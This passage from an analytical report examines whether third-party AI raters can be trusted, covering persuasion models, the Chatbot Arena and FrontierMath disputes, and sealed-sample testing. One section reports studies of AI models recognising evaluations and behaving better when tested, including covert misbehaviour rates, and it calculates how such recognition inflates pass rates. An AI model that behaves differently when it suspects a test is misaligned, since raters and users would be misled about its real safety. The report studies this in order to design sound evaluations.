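For example, at χ = 0.8, if 75% of developers invest, a fifth of the other 25% also pass. Out of every 80 models that pass, 75 are safe, so a pass is worth 9.4. Investing raises the chance of passing by 0.8, which is worth 7.5, so developers with costs up to 7.5 invest. This is also only an illustration, but it suggests that a small loss of credibility does little damage when credibility is high and much more when it is already low.

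Full commitment to a lenient rule can be just as bad. If a pass means a 50% chance that a model is safe, users pay 5 for a model that passes. When 3/7 of unsafe models also pass, doing the safety work raises a developer's expected revenue by only 5 × 4/7, or about 2.9. A developer whose safety work costs 4 would skip it, even though the rater always follows its rule.

### Do people understand commitment?

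The theory makes two demanding assumptions about people, that raters see that binding themselves helps them and that users discount a grade by the right amount. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested both in the laboratory.

The experiment used 384 New York University undergraduates, half as senders, who play the rater's part, and half as receivers, who play the user's. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. A red ball therefore corresponds to a safe model, and a red message to a pass.

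Before the draw, the sender chose how often to send each message for each colour, and the receiver saw this plan. The sender then learned the colour and could secretly revise the plan. The message followed the original plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group, and everybody knew the probability. Pairs changed after each of the 25 paid rounds, and the analysis uses the last ten.

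Fréchette and colleagues predicted that messages would be useless if the original plan counted less than half the time, and that above that level senders would convey as much information as they would with full commitment. They measured information by how closely a perfectly rational receiver's guesses would match the colour of the ball, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right). Their 2019 working paper reports averages of this measure.

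| Chance that the original plan decides | Predicted, senders can lie | Observed, senders can lie | Predicted, senders can only tell the truth or stay silent | Observed, senders can only tell the truth or stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When senders could lie, commitment mattered. In the 80% group, senders' original plans scored 0.43 for information, but their secret revisions scored only 0.02, because most senders sent the red message whatever the colour. The results for 80% and 100% were almost the same, as the theory predicts. But there was no group between 20% and 80%, so the experiment doesn't show whether trust falls suddenly or gradually.

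Receivers also understood commitment. When the sender's plan implied that red was more than 50% likely after a red message, receivers in the 100% group guessed red about 40 percentage points more often than those in the 20% group.

But many senders failed to use their commitment. In the 80% group, about 30% of the strategies amounted to sending the red message every time, even in the public plan. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness. These senders behaved as if they could not bind themselves, and so gave receivers no reason to believe them. About 46% of the strategies were close to the theoretical optimum.

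Receivers also didn't switch from blue to red at exactly 50%, although the theory assumes they do. The sender's best plan against these receivers was somewhat more honest than the theoretical one. A real rater that wanted adoption would probably have to pass fewer than 3/7 of unsafe models.

The two columns for senders who couldn't lie are relevant to raters that have to publish their evidence. With full commitment, the theory predicts the same amount of information whether or not senders can lie, but senders who couldn't lie conveyed more than twice as much as senders who could. A ban on false statements may therefore help even if a rater already seems committed to its rule. However, the participants were students playing for $2, not professional raters, and they knew the exact strength of the commitment, which users of a real rating have to guess.

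### When users can count the passes

Users who can't check individual grades may still be able to check the overall pass rate. In the example with χ = 0.8, the official rule would pass 50% of all models, but 60% pass. Anyone who knows the rule and the share of safe models could notice the difference.

In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a rater whose users see how often it gives each grade but not how it assigns grades to models. The rater can therefore swap grades between models without users noticing, as long as the number of each grade stays the same. Lin and Liu call a rule credible if the rater has nothing to gain from such swaps.

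They compare two examples in which, as before, 30% of the items are good and the optimal rule passes 60%. In one, a school grades students for employers. It gains 2 when a strong student gets a job and 1 when a weak one does. If it swapped their grades, weak students would get jobs in place of strong ones, and the school would lose. The school therefore keeps to the full-commitment rule, even though nobody can see how it grades.

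The other example is a used-car dealer who grades his own cars. He gains 2 from any sale, but an unsold good car is worth 1 to him and an unsold bad one is worth nothing. He would like to fail all the good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones instead, because he would keep the good cars and the pass rate would still be 60%.

No other grading rule would let the dealer sell cars. Suppose buyers buy cars with some grade. At least half of those cars must be good. Since only 30% of all cars are good, buyers must reject some other grade. The dealer can then swap good cars from the accepted grade with bad cars from the rejected one without changing how many cars get each grade. Buyers expect this, so they buy nothing.

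If the rater gains the same from every pass, it gains nothing by swapping, so public totals are enough to make any rule credible. Otherwise, credibility depends on whether the rater gains more from passing a safe model or an unsafe one. Like the school, a rater that fears a scandal gains more from passing a safe model. But the developer of an unsafe model cannot pass honestly and may offer more future business in return for a pass, which puts the rater in the dealer's position. Griffin and Tang found that the weakest CDOs got the largest upward adjustments, which suggests that this can happen, although in that case the totals changed as well.

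Totals are also informative only if the rater assesses enough models. If a rule passes 60% of models on average and the rater assesses only ten, eight or more will pass about one time in six by chance. The pass rate should also rise if models are getting safer, even if the rater follows its rule.

Users may also learn whether past grades proved accurate. In *Persuasion for the long run*, Best and Quigley study a rater whose credibility comes only from its wish to protect its record of accuracy. They find that if users see the full record, keeping the rater honest often requires punishments that waste some of the benefit, even when users can check accuracy perfectly. The rater can do as well as it would with full commitment if users see only coarse summary statistics.

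### Rules that never leave the rater worse off than silence

A rater may be especially tempted to break its rule when the rule requires it to report bad news that users would not otherwise hear. In *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) look for rules that never require such reports.

In their example, a credit agency wants a lender to approve loans. The lender makes a small loan if the chance of repayment is at least 30% and a huge one if repayment is certain. Half of all borrowers will repay. The agency gains 1 from a small loan and 10 from a huge one, so its best rule is to reveal whether each borrower will repay, which earns it 5 on average. But each time it reveals that a borrower won't repay, it gets nothing, whereas silence would have earned it 1.

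Zhang and colleagues restrict the agency to a top grade and an ordinary grade, so it can't give a failing one. Its best rule gives the top grade to 4/7 of good borrowers and the ordinary grade to everyone else, which earns it about 3.6. The restriction changes nothing in the 30% example, because users wouldn't adopt an unrated model anyway, so the rater loses nothing by failing one.

A rule of giving awards but never failing anyone is easier for a rater to follow because it removes one reason to cheat, though not necessarily the strongest. The agency would still gain 9 by giving a bad borrower the top grade instead of the ordinary one.

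### Follow-up tests that users never hear about

A rater can also follow its published rule exactly and still mislead users by running extra tests and publishing only the favourable results. This differs from rating shopping because the rater, not the developer, chooses which results to publish. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a similar problem with drug trials. Only about 41% of trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 reported them to American regulators by the one-year deadline.

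In this model, the rater commits to one public test and publishes the result. It can then run more tests in private, but users don't know how many. In the main example, users have three options, which the rater values at 0, 2 and 3. For an AI system, users might reject it, pilot it if the chance that it is safe is at least a third, or deploy it fully if the chance is at least two thirds.

Suppose the public test leaves a 50% chance that the model is safe, which is enough for users to run a pilot. The rater can then run a conclusive test in private. If the model is safe, the rater publishes the result and users deploy the model. If not, the rater says nothing and hopes users will still run the pilot.

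Users who suspect this will treat silence as evidence that the model is unsafe. If they think there is a 60% chance that the rater ran the extra test, silence lowers their estimate of the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 29%, and they reject it. A rater that never ran an extra test suffers too, because it can't prove that it didn't.

Dai and colleagues show when a rater can do as well as it would with full commitment, whatever users believe about its capacity for extra tests. In settings like this one, it can do so only if its best public test never produces a result that selective follow-up could improve. The pass/fail rule in the 30% example meets this condition. A pass already leads to adoption, and a fail proves that the model is unsafe, so no further test can help. The three-option example doesn't meet it, because selective follow-up could improve the middle result. This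 is one advantage of a pass mark over a scale with several grades.

The problem also disappears if users know exactly how many extra tests the rater can run. If the number is three, the rater can run three meaningless tests and publish them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. If users are nearly certain of the number, the rater can do nearly as well as with full commitment. Users of AI ratings are rarely that certain, because an automated test can take only minutes to repeat.

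### Users who take grades at face value

In the models so far, users know the rule and interpret each grade accordingly. In *Signaling With Commitment*, the model of the analyst who is tempted to exaggerate, Boleslavsky and Shadmehr also study what happens as more users take grades at face value. Grades become less informative if the rater can't commit to a rule, but they can become more informative if it can.

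To see how, suppose half of all models are safe, and giving an unsafe model the high grade costs the rater as much as losing 40% of users. Users who know the policy are fairly easy to please, and three quarters of them adopt at a 50% chance of safety. The formulas then give these results:

| Users who take grades at face value | The rater's best policy |
|---|---|
| 5% | Give every model the low grade |
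| 20% | Give the high grade to 62.5% of safe models and 37.5% of unsafe ones |
| 35% | Give every model the high grade |

When few users take grades at face value, the high grade wins too little extra adoption to justify the penalty. When many do, the rater gives every model the high grade. The grades carry information only between these extremes, and even then the rater deliberately gives some safe models the low grade. If every safe model got the high grade, a low grade would prove that a model was unsafe, and informed users would never adopt it. The rater keeps many of those users by giving the low grade to some safe models too.

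The rater may even do better by reversing its grades when informed users are reluctant to adopt a model that may be unsafe. Suppose 30% of models are safe, a fifth of users take grades at face value, and only 9% of the others would adopt a model with a 30% chance of being safe. The penalty is now equivalent to losing just 8% of users. With honest grades, 30% of users adopt on average. If the rater instead gives unsafe models the high grade and safe models the low grade, informed users know the grades are reversed and adopt the safe models, while face-value users adopt the unsafe ones. Average adoption is then 38%, or about 32% after subtracting the penalty.

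An AI rater that openly published such a rule today would be ridiculed. But Boleslavsky and Shadmehr cite a study of American financial analysts that found a similar pattern, with institutions selling highly rated assets while individual investors bought them. The example shows that holding a rater to its rule doesn't protect people who never read it.

The result changes again if the rater can send private reports to informed customers. When informed users are hard to please, the rater would give every model the high grade in public and tell its informed customers the truth in private. Face-value users would then adopt every model, which is better for them than the backwards grades because they get the safe models as well as the unsafe ones.

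### Which model fits which AI rater

The right model depends mainly on what users can see and which part of the process the rater controls.

| Model | Kind of rater it fits | Closest current example |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | Applies a fixed formula to data that outsiders can largely check | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
| Credibility χ | Gives a verdict based on evidence that users can't see | AIUC-1 certificates, audits with redacted reports |
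| Credible persuasion | Assesses many systems and publishes how many pass | None yet; licensed IVOs could become one |
| Selective disclosure | Runs both public and private tests | Gray Swan |
| Face-value users | Publishes simple grades that the press repeats | AI Safety Index |

These matches describe how the raters work and aren't evidence that any of them has cheated. The credibility model would apply even to a perfectly honest certifier, because users have to form a view of χ without seeing the evidence.

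AIUC also has features of more than one model. If it certified a bad agent, it would bear insurance losses, which work like the penalty for exaggeration in Boleslavsky and Shadmehr's model.

The AI Safety Index fits these models less well because they all assume that the rater wants users to adopt the AI models it rates. Critics might suspect that the Index's publisher, which campaigns on AI risk, wants to discourage adoption. Suppose 70% of AI models are safe and users adopt one unless they think it is more likely than not to be unsafe. If a hostile rater fails every AI model whenever it is free to choose, users will still adopt those that fail unless the rater's credibility is at least 4/7. Users can therefore ignore warnings from a rater known for harshness, just as they disbelieve praise from a lenient one.

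## Cases in which AI raters changed or departed from stated rules

The models above assume that the official rule stays the same and ask only whether the rater follows it. Real raters also rewrite their rules, often for good reasons. Test questions turn out to contain errors, models outgrow easy tests, and developers learn to game old measures. Four questions help to tell a legitimate revision from a breach:

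1. Did the rater announce the change before it took effect?
2. Does the change apply to every developer?
3. Did the rater recompute old results, or at least mark them as old?
4. Did anyone with an interest in the results gain influence or access that others lacked?

Advance notice of a rule change matters because developers invest according to the rule they expect. Recomputing old scores under the new rule matters because users may otherwise think the models have changed when only the test has. Skipping one of these steps doesn't prove a breach, since a rater that discovers a leaked question may have to drop it without notice, but a secret exception for one developer is hard to excuse.

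### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 the operators of Arena, the voting site then called Chatbot Arena, explained why the version of Meta's Llama 4 on their leaderboard differed from the one people could download. Meta had customised the leaderboard version to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they promised new policies.

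Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had a wider problem. They combined records of about two million head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. Models sometimes name the wrong company, so this method is approximate.

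"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. A developer could see how each variant scored and then release only the best, which amounts to rating shopping with a single rater.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

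### Unequal sampling and quiet removals

The site also decides how often each model appears. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the startup Reka's models never exceeded 3.3%. A developer whose models appear more often receives more user questions, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%.

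To see how much the data might help a model, they trained three versions of one on different data mixtures and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site's users. An AI judge compared the answers with those of a Llama model.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general exam benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
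| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the win rate on the site's kind of question but did nothing for the general exam.

The removals were harder to notice because the site's software listed only 47 models as retired, while Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

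Removing a model can distort a ranking because the scoring method assumes constant conditions, but users' questions change. For example, questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but was removed early would have missed most of the benefit. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through a shift from one kind of task to another changed the ranking of the other three.

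Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that the study began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. Their stake in the rankings is a reason to check their interpretation carefully, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied that large companies got special treatment. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January, more than OpenAI or xAI. But some of Cohere's tests were experiments for the "Leaderboard Illusion" study.

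LMArena also objected that open models made up 40.9% of the site's data, not 8.8%. This disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models, or 38.6% together.

The more important dispute is about how much private testing raises a score. The paper's simulated estimate is inconsistent, appearing once as about 100 points from ten variants and once as about 50 points from twenty. LMArena replied that the result depends on how widely the variants differ, which the researchers had assumed. That criticism seems right. LMArena estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would raise a score by about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

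The experiment with identical copies allows a rough check of LMArena's figure. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if the margins are 95% intervals. Publishing the better of two identical copies would then add 6 points to the score on average, the best of ten would add 17, and the best of 27 would add 22. More votes would shrink these gains, so LMArena's figure is plausible for a model with many votes.

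LMArena argued that the gap between the two copies was statistical noise because their margins of error overlapped. This is true, but a developer that publishes its highest score benefits from that noise.

When variants really differ, choosing the best one also finds a model voters prefer, and new votes won't remove that part of the gain. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The argument would be stronger if all developers had known they could test many variants at once.

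LMArena was also right that the doubled win rate came from an AI judge and a fixed set of questions. The result shows that data from the site can help a model with similar questions, but not how much that data would raise the model's score with human voters.

### What the site had disclosed, and what it changed

LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, had published a policy that allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results in private. Only publicly available models would appear on the leaderboard. The policy didn't mention testing many variants at once. Judged by the four questions, this was more a gap in the rule than a broken promise, and the gap helped the developers who knew about it.

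The sampling and removals look more like a breach. According to Singh and colleagues, LMArena's December 2024 policy committed it to a consistent sampling rate and set conditions for retiring models, but it quietly removed some models that didn't meet those conditions. LMArena answered that its policy explained the sampling, and that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

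The operators have since changed several rules. The table draws on two versions of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, one from around mid-2025 and one published that September, and on Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, from April 2026.

| Practice | Policy in 2024 | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing several private variants | Not mentioned | Open to all developers, with no fixed limit |
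| Scores that include votes from before release | No special mark | "Preliminary" until enough new votes arrive |
| Retired models | No promise of a public list | Public list from June 2025 |
| Sharing votes with the public | 20% | 100% promised from July 2025, but only "a fraction" since September 2025 |

The "preliminary" label goes further than LMArena's original plan, which would have applied only to developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. New votes should gradually remove the part of a score that came from luck. In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site also began to give more weight to rare match-ups, which reduces the effect of unequal sampling on scores.

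Under the April 2026 policy, a developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. A developer that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the version on the site and the released version are identical, which addresses the problem with Llama 4. But developers can still withdraw private variants and keep their scores secret. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

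Arena's changelog makes its later revisions much easier to judge. On 30 September 2026, Arena changed how it measures whether AI agents respond to correction, because the old score gave no credit to models that needed no correcting. It explained the problem, applied the new method to every model and promised recalculated scores. However, it published the changelog entry when it made the change, not before.

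Another entry, from July 2026, is less satisfactory. Arena announced that the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards now include only votes from 1 July onwards, but gave no reason. There may be a good reason, such as a change in the version the site was using. But an exception for a single model needs an explanation, especially from a company that now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. That business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

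### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath concerned access to the test questions. The research group Epoch AI announced this benchmark of unpublished, very difficult maths problems in November 2024. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25%, as Fortune (2025) reported.

A new version of the FrontierMath paper, published the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. OpenAI's ownership and access became public in January 2025, after a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The people writing the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not even to email each other about the problems, so many assumed that no AI company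 would see their work.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post and said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who funded the benchmark or that OpenAI could see the data. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which Epoch couldn't share with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. But Epoch could have told contributors more than it did, because the contract allowed it to say that an AI company was paying.

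OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Besiroglu reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Several people replied that this agreement left a large gap. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can use the results to choose between designs, even if it never trains on the questions. Rivals without access to the test can't do this.

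Epoch's main safeguard was a set of problems it would withhold from OpenAI, but its accounts of this set conflicted. Besiroglu described it as unseen by OpenAI and already useful for independent checks. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that the team was still developing it. Epoch later clarified that it was finalising 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, accused Epoch of muddling the facts.

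Fifty problems are also too few to detect moderate cheating. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, its score on the other 50 would have to be about 12% or lower before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap.

Epoch's lead mathematician believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without its own test. Epoch's later independent tests are hard to compare with OpenAI's result. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI ran its evaluation on 180 problems, while Epoch's tests used 290. OpenAI may also have used better supporting software or more computing power.

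Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, and the scoring rule was the same for everyone. But its rivals lacked that access, and people who relied on the benchmark couldn't discount the result for the risk this created, because neither organisation had told them about it.

Epoch promised that in future it would tell the public and all contributors about industry funding and data access. On its page for the old version, Epoch now states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists Epoch's contracts with AI companies, including later ones with OpenAI.

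### Correcting the FrontierMath problems

In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two of the benchmark's hardest problems. It regraded existing answers to one and corrected the wording of the other. It then gave the reworded problem to every model that had scored over 10% on the hardest set. Only OpenAI's models gained from the two corrections.

Epoch AI published its rule for choosing which models to retest, and the rule didn't depend on who had made them. Without that information, OpenAI's funding of the test might raise suspicions of favouritism. The rule left out weaker models, which might have gained about two percentage points each from the corrected problem.

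A much larger revision followed. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that new scores would follow after human checks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

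Epoch kept the old version of FrontierMath available, labelled as old, and calculated new scores for a selection of notable models. Scores rose, but the ranking stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors were embarrassing, but Epoch handled the revision well. It gave a month's warning, applied the corrections to everyone and didn't mix old scores with new ones.

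Epoch's list of funders includes OpenAI, an interested party, for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, which may be this review. The list doesn't show what OpenAI paid for or whether the company had any say in the corrections.

### Comparing scores across editions

Epoch can rerun a corrected test on any model that is still available, and Arena can recalculate scores from its stored votes. This is harder for indexes that rate companies, because their scores depend on people judging documents.

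The Foundation Model Transparency Index published new indicators in 2025 and applied them to every company, so the change was a revision of its rules, not a breach. But readers can't compare that year's scores directly with earlier ones.

A fairer comparison would use only the indicators that stayed the same, and would count those that kept their names but became stricter as new. Suppose 70 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers replaced the other 30. A company met 50 of the 70 unchanged indicators in the old edition and 45 in the new one. It met 15 of the 30 indicators that were replaced and 5 of the 30 new ones. Its total falls from 65 to 50, but only 5 of those 15 points reflect a decline in what it disclosed on the same questions, and the other 10 come from the change of questions.

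The AI Safety Index changed less in summer 2026. Even if its two new indicators lowered a company's grade in their area by a full letter, the company's overall score would fall by only about 0.17 points. The gap between Anthropic and Meta was 1.34 points, so the new indicators can't explain differences that large.

The changes in the panel are a bigger obstacle to comparing small differences. The Future of Life Institute could measure their effect by asking its current reviewers to regrade a few companies using the previous edition's evidence. If the new grades were 0.2 lower on average, a company whose published score fell by 0.2 would probably not have got worse. Until someone does this, readers can infer almost nothing from a change of a few hundredths between editions.

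### Which departures come to light

The Arena and FrontierMath disputes both involved public tests of what models can do, rather than safety certificates or confidential audits. This doesn't mean that certifiers and auditors keep their rules better. Singh and colleagues could investigate Arena because it publishes some of its votes and lets anyone talk to the anonymous models. The FrontierMath arrangement became widely known because a contractor wrote about it. Outsiders have far less to work with when an auditor examines private records and gives its report only to the developer.

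Suppose there are ten open raters and ten secretive ones, and two in each group break their rules. If outsiders discover 80% of the breaches by open raters and 10% of those by secretive ones, they will find an average of 1.6 cases among the open raters and 0.2 among the secretive ones. The open raters will look eight times worse even though both groups break their rules equally often. So we can't infer from known cases how common breaches are, or which kind of rater commits more of them.

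These cases also provide little evidence about whether money was the cause. Singh and colleagues recorded most of the unequal treatment on Chatbot Arena before the site began selling evaluations in September 2025. In its 2024 policy, the site said it relied on gifts with no strings attached, though these included credits for using AI models, which developers might have supplied. Singh and colleagues suggest that the unequal treatment arose because a small team under heavy demand made one concession after another to large developers.

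## Ways to bind a rater to its rule

Arena published some of its votes, which helped outsiders discover that it had treated developers unequally. A rater that wants users to trust it can go further and publish evidence that it can't later alter, so that anyone can catch a breach of its rule. Where a rating rests on judgement that outsiders can't check, something else has to deter breaches, such as the threat of lost business, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

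### Sealing the choice of test cases

Suppose a rater will use 60 of its 10,000 test cases. The developer can prepare for those 60 if the rater names them beforehand, but if the rater names them only afterwards, nobody can tell whether it dropped a few that the system failed.

A cryptographic commitment solves both problems. The rater adds a long random number to its list and runs both through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short code. It publishes the code before the test and reveals the list and the random number afterwards. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check whether the codes match.

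*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives the two properties this method needs. The code must reveal nothing about the list, and the rater must be unable to pass off a different list as the original. The random number provides the first, because without it a developer could try likely lists until one matched. The hash function provides the second, because nobody knows a practical way to find two lists with the same code.

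The seal proves only that the rater didn't change its choice. A rater that wants to help a developer can pick 60 easy cases, seal them and later reveal them honestly. It can also privately send the developer the list.

A public lottery can prevent anyone from leaking the sample of test items in advance or rigging the draw. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol in which the owner of a secret test set first seals every item and registers the seal with several independent servers. A network that publishes a random number every three seconds then determines which items the owner must reveal, so nobody knows the sample beforehand. The draw is fair as long as at least one of the required servers correctly records when the seal arrived and any colluding network operators are too few to control the numbers.

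Requiring the rater to reveal a random sample of its hidden questions would let outsiders check their quality. If 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty and the rater has to reveal 100, the sample will almost certainly include a faulty one. If only one question is faulty, the chance is 10%. Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 42% of the problems in the old version of FrontierMath, so a random sample of 20 would have contained about eight of them. Reviewers would still have had to spot the errors, and Epoch couldn't have kept using the revealed problems as hidden ones.

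Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't show whether the owner sealed the right set. A rater could leave out its worst questions before the draw.

### Systems that recognise tests

Secret test cases also don't help much if the AI system can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did better than its predecessors.

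A model that recognises a test may not act on it. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests that includes robot control, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. But some tasks may prompt both suspicion and caution, and the paper finds that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes.

Experiments that change a model's reasoning provide better evidence of cause. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one in which researchers removed OpenAI's o3 model's reasoning about being tested, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as those that didn't.

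The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the test, which is a problem for a rater that has to publish one number. According to the same paper, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### Sixty cases without a failure

Recognising test cases can make a system much more likely to pass. Suppose a certificate requires a system to get through 60 test cases without a failure. A system that fails 10% of the time in real use passes with probability 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. If it recognises 90% of the test cases and never fails on those, it fails only 1% of the time under test and passes with probability 0.99^60, or about 55%.

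| Share of test cases the system recognises | Failure rate under test | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 1% | 55% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

At 90% recognition, the test can't distinguish this system from one that really fails only 1% of the time. Using about 630 cases would bring this system's chance of passing back down to 0.2%, but a system that really fails 1% of the time would then almost never pass either. If this system recognises every case, adding more cases doesn't help.

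Recognition also weakens the developer's incentive to invest in safety. In the earlier example, safety work costs 4 and a trusted pass is worth 10, so doing the work nets 6. At 90% recognition, skipping the work earns 5.5 on average, so doing it is still slightly better. At 95%, the unsafe system passes 74% of the time, so skipping the work earns 7.4 on average and becomes the better choice.

### Drawing the cases from real use

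One way to close the gap between tests and real use comes from deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*. The rater doesn't write test cases at all. It examines a secret sample of the requests that the system handles in ordinary use:

1. The rater picks at random which of the coming requests it will examine, for example the 212th and the 3,540th.
2. It seals the list and publishes the code before the first request arrives.
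3. The system handles every request as usual.
4. An independent assessor judges the answers on the list.
5. The rater reveals the list along with the results, and anyone can check it against the code.

Neither the system nor the developer can tell which requests count, so the failure rate in the sample is, on average, the failure rate in real use. In the 60-case example, the system's chance of passing returns to 0.2%. This holds even if the system sometimes suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes the general point that a test remains reasonably representative if a model meets the same kinds of task in tests and in real use, because the same tasks will arouse its suspicion in both.

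deVadoss also calculates what happens with a larger and more forgiving test. The certificate is meant to show that a system fails less than 5% of the time, and it allows up to 11 failures in 400 cases. A system that really fails 6% of the time should not get it. If the system recognises every test case and avoids 60% of its usual failures on them, it gets the certificate 74.3% of the time. With a sealed sample of real use, it does so 0.2% of the time. These are calculations with assumed numbers, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real AI system.

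The sealed sample could also be used to penalise whoever certified the system earlier for inaccurate predictions. deVadoss would compare the certifier's predicted failure rate with the sampled outcomes and penalise the squared error, so the certifier would do best by predicting the true rate. If the comparison used recognisable tests instead, the certifier in the 60-case example would do best by predicting the misleadingly low rate of 1%.

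The developer must not control the judging in step 4, or it could excuse its own failures. A careless or friendly rater might also leak the list. One remedy would be to combine the two proposals. The developer would first seal its records of all requests, and a public lottery would then pick the sample. There would be no list to leak, but someone would have to check that the developer hadn't left requests out of the records.

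Sampling real use is least helpful for rare dangers. If one request in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, a random sample of 60 requests has only a 0.6% chance of including one. Sampling can also miss failures that affect a small group of users. In another of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails 15% of the time for 1% of its users and 2% of the time for everyone else, yet it still passes the 400-case test 85% of the time. A rater therefore needs hostile prompts as well, though a system may recognise those as tests.

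### Real conversations before release

A sample of real use comes too late for a buyer deciding about a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to approximate one before release. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, has the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and counts how many of the new answers are bad.

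When OpenAI asked it to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional test cases as tests. The simulation method's estimates of how often a problem would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and it can't measure problems that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

Here the developer owns the conversations and runs the test, so this isn't yet a third-party rating. An outside rater can use public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, tests this approach with a collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were generally within a factor of about three of the real rates, but were far worse for the failures most closely tied to AI agents. The older conversations contain little agent work, which is what certificates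 such as AIUC-1 cover.

### Running the test on protected hardware

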